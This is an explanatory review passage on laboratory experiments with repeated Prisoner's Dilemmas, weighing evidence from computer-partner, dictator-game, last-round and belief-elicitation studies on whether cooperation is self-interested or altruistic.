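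The payoffs were T = 120, R = 75, P = 30 and S = 15, in points worth a cent each. This makes g equal to 1, as in the standard example, so a selfish player should cooperate in every round when δ is above 1/2 and defect in every round when it is below. A hundred students and 149 online workers each played 24 supergames, four at each of six values of δ. The table gives first-round cooperation at the lowest and highest values. Duffy and colleagues estimated the figures for human partners from Dal Bó and Fréchette's pooled data.

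| | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.7 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students with the computer | 9.5% | 76% | 67 points |
| Online workers with the computer | 25.5% | 74% | 48 points |
| Human partners, no experience | 45.5% | 56% | 10.5 points |
| Human partners, after 25 supergames | 16% | 63% | 47 points |

Students responded more strongly to δ when playing the computer than people do when playing each other, even people with long practice. Altruism can't explain the 67-point rise, since no other person benefits from cooperation with a computer, and a fixed habit of cooperating would have raised the cooperation rates at low and high δ equally. These students were mostly willing to cooperate for their own later gain. However, the rise among online workers was about the same as among experienced human pairs, so the type of subject also matters.

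At δ = 0.1, experienced people cooperate 16% of the time with human partners and 9.5% of the time with a computer. If they cooperated mainly out of concern for their partners, the rate with a computer should be close to zero. In a similar in-person experiment that Duffy and colleagues ran with 101 other students, the rate was 15%. Much of the cooperation that remains where it cannot be an equilibrium may therefore be error or habit, though this comparison across different experiments is rough.

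Subjects did not switch cleanly from defection to cooperation at δ = 1/2. At δ = 0.4, more than half of them opened with cooperation. That mistake loses little, because always cooperating earns only 15 points less on average than always defecting. But the size of the loss can't be the whole explanation. About a quarter of students opened with defection at δ = 0.7, where always defecting forgoes 60 points, while fewer than a tenth opened with cooperation at δ = 0.1, where always cooperating forgoes only 40.

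Only 2 of the 100 students and 1 of the 149 online workers made the optimal choice every time. About half of each group cooperated at least once after defecting, which can only lose money against a partner that never cooperates again after a defection. Duffy and colleagues suggest that people roughly estimate what cooperation is worth and otherwise rely on what usually works outside the laboratory. In line with this, self-described patience predicted more cooperation, but only among subjects with lower scores on a reasoning test. Self-described altruism did not predict cooperation in any of these groups.

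Many subjects cooperated for a few rounds and then defected for the rest of the supergame. This is never optimal against Grim when δ is constant. Duffy and colleagues call it "end-timing" and think the subjects were trying to guess the last round. Students did it in 10% of supergames in the first half of the experiment and 14% in the second. It would be the right plan for someone who believed the experimenter was sure to stop at a particular round, which is close to what Selten and colleagues feared about random endings. In a game between two people, a researcher would probably mistake this late defection for mistrust or a slip.

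The steep response to δ may be partly due to the design. Each subject saw six values of δ and could compare them, while subjects in the pooled experiments usually played many supergames under the same conditions. Also, choosing a best response to an announced strategy is only part of reaching an equilibrium. Two people have to settle on strategies that are best responses to each other, without being told what the other will do.

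### Generosity measured outside the game

Another approach is to keep the human partner and measure generosity separately. *Who Cooperates in Repeated Games* (Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand, 2014) analysed 278 people who played repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas with δ = 7/8. Cooperating cost a player 2 units and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8 units, depending on the session. The computer reversed one move in eight at random, and players could not tell whether a partner's defection was deliberate.

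When the benefit was 3, always defecting was the only equilibrium. Without the random reversals, Grim would have sustained cooperation, since its threshold is 2/3. With the higher benefits, players could also open with cooperation in equilibrium.

After these games, most subjects played a dictator game, in which they alone decided how to divide $6 between themselves and a stranger who would take part later. Of these subjects, 45% gave something. In the game without a cooperative equilibrium, givers cooperated an estimated 16 percentage points more than people who gave nothing. In the other games, the estimated difference was 4 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

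Players' strategies followed the same pattern. People who gave nothing were more likely than others to always defect when cooperation could not be an equilibrium, but if anything less likely when it could. This makes sense if selfish players were trying to maximize their earnings, because cooperative strategies earned the most in games where cooperation could be an equilibrium.

The reasons subjects gave also suggest self-interest. When asked why they would cooperate after each possible outcome of the previous round, at least three quarters rated earning the most points in the long run above helping the other player. But subjects who wanted to avoid upsetting their partner also tended to cooperate more overall, and people may give whatever reason makes their past choices look sensible.

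Dreber and colleagues also checked whether altruism could explain the mix of strategies. A weight of 0.22 on the partner's earnings fits the game with a benefit of 3 fairly well. With a benefit of 8, the same weight favours always cooperating or defecting only after three defections in a row, but few subjects did either. Play in that game is also hard to reconcile with self-interest, because 23% of subjects always defected even though this earned about 21 units per supergame and the best strategies earned nearly 30. Dreber and colleagues attributed this to pessimistic beliefs that the random reversals made hard to correct.

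The contrast between the games is tentative because it rests on 72 subjects in the game without a cooperative equilibrium, and the difference in how giving relates to cooperation is statistically significant only after adjusting for characteristics such as gender and age. Without those adjustments, giving was not significantly related to first-round cooperation, which doesn't depend on the partner's behaviour, in either kind of game. Subjects also made their gifts after the repeated games, so their luck in those games could have affected their generosity, although the main results held after adjusting for earnings.

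Dictator giving is also a demanding test of altruism. Giving away a dollar costs a dollar, so a person who puts a constant weight on a stranger's money gives only if that weight is at least 1. Cooperating costs 2 and gives the partner 8, so a weight of 1/4 is enough, even in a single round. Many people who kept the whole $6 could therefore have cared enough to cooperate, and giving would then fail to predict cooperation even if people cooperated out of concern for their partner.

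However, people with such weights would have little reason to punish. With a benefit of 8, about 70% of subjects used strategies that start by cooperating and punish defection, sometimes only after two or three defections. Plain altruism explains this poorly, but the objection still holds for people whose concern for their partner depends on how the partner behaves.

### Behaviour in the last round

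Cooperating in a known last round can't bring any later reward. Experienced subjects in Embrey and colleagues' eight-round games often cooperated in the first round but hardly ever in the last. Selfishness could explain this drop, but so could a desire to cooperate only with cooperators. Many partners had already defected by the last round, and someone with that desire would have stopped cooperating in response, or would have defected in the last round because they expected their partner to.

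To deal with this, an experimenter can ask what each subject would do for every combination of the partner's action and whether the round is the last. Ernesto Reuben and Sigrid Suetens did so in 2012. According to Dreber and colleagues, they sorted subjects into four types, which differ as follows:

| Type | Partner cooperates, game may continue | Partner cooperates, last round | Partner defects |
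|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish reputation builder | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |
| Strong reciprocator | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
| Unconditional cooperator | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Unconditional defector | Defects | Defects | Defects |

The second column of choices separates reputation builders from reciprocators. In the standard example, a reciprocator takes 3 there when 5 is available. Reuben and Suetens concluded that most subjects were selfish. Cabral and colleagues, who also varied whether subjects knew that a round was the last, reached the same conclusion in 2010 and rejected one model in which players reward past kindness.

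Defecting in the last round shows only that any concern a player has for the other is too weak to outweigh the temptation. Suppose a player puts a weight of 0.3 on the partner's payoff and 0.7 on their own when ahead, but ignores the partner's payoff when behind. In the standard example, defecting on a cooperator is then worth 5 × 0.7 = 3.5 to this player, against 3 for mutual cooperation, so the player defects in the last round and is classed as selfish. But the gain from defecting is only 0.5 instead of 2, while the loss in each later round is still 2, because both players then get 1 instead of 3. Cooperating with a Grim partner is therefore worthwhile once δ reaches 0.5/(0.5 + 2) = 0.2, compared with 0.5 for a player who cares only about money. When δ is between 0.2 and 0.5, this player cooperates out of both self-interest and concern for the partner, but the last-round test misses the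 concern.

Last-round cooperation isn't clear evidence of kindness either, because some of it is probably error. With the Grim computer, 7.6% of the students' choices after the first round were to cooperate after they had defected. This mistake was more common than last-round cooperation in Embrey and colleagues' experiment. Asking about last and earlier rounds side by side could also suggest to subjects that their answers should differ.

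Two other studies are less conclusive. William Harbaugh and Kate Krause had children play a public goods game with a fixed number of rounds and then a dictator game. Children who gave more in the dictator game had contributed more in the first round of the public goods game, but not in the last, where generosity should matter most if it sustains contributions. The sample had fewer than 30 children. Andreoni and Miller told subjects how likely they were to face a computer playing tit-for-tat, and cooperation rose with that probability. The reputation model of Kreps and colleagues predicts this, but subjects who simply wanted to cooperate with partners who would cooperate back would behave the same way.

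### Beliefs about the partner

If cooperation is self-interested, it should be a good response to what the player expects the partner to do. Testing this requires data on expectations as well as choices. Gill and Rosokha (2026), in *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, used an experiment in which 394 students played 25 supergames with δ = 3/4. The payoffs were the same as in Dal Bó and Fréchette's 2011 experiment, with R at 32, 40 or 48. At the start of each supergame, students chose one of ten strategies, such as Grim or always defecting, and the computer played it for them. In the first and last supergames, they also estimated what share of the others had chosen each strategy, and were paid more for accurate estimates.

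In the first supergame, about a quarter of subjects chose an exact best response to their own estimates, and about half chose a strategy worth at least 95% as much as the best one. If only one of the ten strategies was best, a subject choosing at random would pick it a tenth of the time. So subjects' choices fit their expectations fairly well, though far from perfectly.

Gill and Rosokha (2024) found that subjects who met a cooperative partner became more optimistic and cooperated more afterwards. Since partners changed at random, this suggests that beliefs influence choices. But meeting a cooperative partner may also make people feel more generous towards the next one.

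In 2024, Masaki Aoyagi, Guillaume Fréchette and Sevgi Yuksel estimated strategies and beliefs about strategies from play in individual rounds. They showed that a model in which players think different numbers of steps ahead could produce patterns like those in their data, but did not estimate how common each kind of player was.

#### Levels of reasoning

Gill and Rosokha (2026) provide such estimates for their own subjects. They use the level-k model, in which a level-0 player picks a strategy at random. A level-1 player expects everyone else to be level 0 and chooses a best response, and a level-2 player does the same but expects everyone else to be level 1. Allowing for some error, they tested which level, if any, fitted both a subject's choice and estimates.

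The share of subjects who fitted only level 2 rose from 20% in the first supergame to 33% in the last, while the share who fitted only level 1 fell from 15% to 8%. Many fitted both levels, and about a third fitted neither. Subjects who scored higher on a test of abstract reasoning were more likely to be level 2 than level 1, but the scores did not predict whether subjects cooperated.

This last result fits self-interested reasoning, which can lead to either action depending on the payoffs. Gill and Rosokha assigned subjects who fitted both levels to the level that better matched those subjects' beliefs. In the first supergame with R = 32, 84% of level-2 subjects chose to always defect. With R = 48, none chose a strategy that opens with defection, and 36% chose to always cooperate.

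Always cooperating can be a selfish best response, even though it looks like the most altruistic strategy. With R = 48, a player who is certain that the partner uses Grim expects 48 × 4 = 192 from any of the six listed strategies that never defect first, including always cooperating, so checking choices against beliefs can't separate an altruist from an egoist in that case. With R = 32, only subjects who fitted neither level chose to always cooperate. They might have been altruists, but confusion is just as plausible, because they were also more likely to choose the strategy that plays at random.

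The classification favours the level-k model. Gill and Rosokha set the allowance for error to maximise the share of subjects who fitted exactly one level. A subject who reports 10% for each of ten strategies may hold level-1 beliefs or may not know what to answer. The definition of random play also depends on the list of strategies, so adding another that opens with cooperation would make a level-1 player more optimistic without changing the game. In the first supergame, subjects chose a strategy before they reported their beliefs. This order kept the belief question from influencing their choice but let them adjust their reported beliefs to justify that choice.

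Nor is a best response to mistaken beliefs equilibrium play. A level-1 player acts out of self-interest, but expects random play that never occurs.

### Which observations can decide

The table groups the main observations by what they can establish about a player who understands the payoffs. "Self-interest" means that the player is trying to earn money for themselves. Self-interested play is equilibrium play when each player's strategy is also a best response to the other's.

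| Observation | Reading | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates with a Grim computer when δ is high and defects when it is low | Self-interest | Nobody else benefits, and the partner's strategy is known |
| Cooperates with a cooperator while the game may continue, but defects on one in a known last round | Self-interest, possibly with some concern for the partner | The future made the difference |
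| Chooses a best response to accurate beliefs, and changes strategy when δ or the payoffs make another one pay more | Equilibrium play | Choices follow both the incentives and what others do |
| Repeatedly cooperates with a known cooperator in a known last round | Cooperative motive | It costs money and can't bring any back |
| Cooperates more with a Grim computer when its earnings go to a real person | Cooperative motive | Only the beneficiary differs |
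| Opens with cooperation when δ is high | Cannot decide | Both motives recommend it |
| Cooperates when δ is too low for equilibrium | Cannot decide | Many people do so even with a computer |
| Plays tit-for-tat | Cannot decide | It can be a way to deter defection or to return kindness |
| Defects late in a game with a random end | Cannot decide | The player may mistrust the partner or be guessing at the last round |

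None of the experiments above produced the fifth observation. To test for it, Duffy and colleagues' design would need only one change, paying the computer's points to another subject in half of the supergames. The computer's strategy would stay the same and subjects would still know it, so a difference in cooperation between the two halves would measure how much they cared about the person who received the money.
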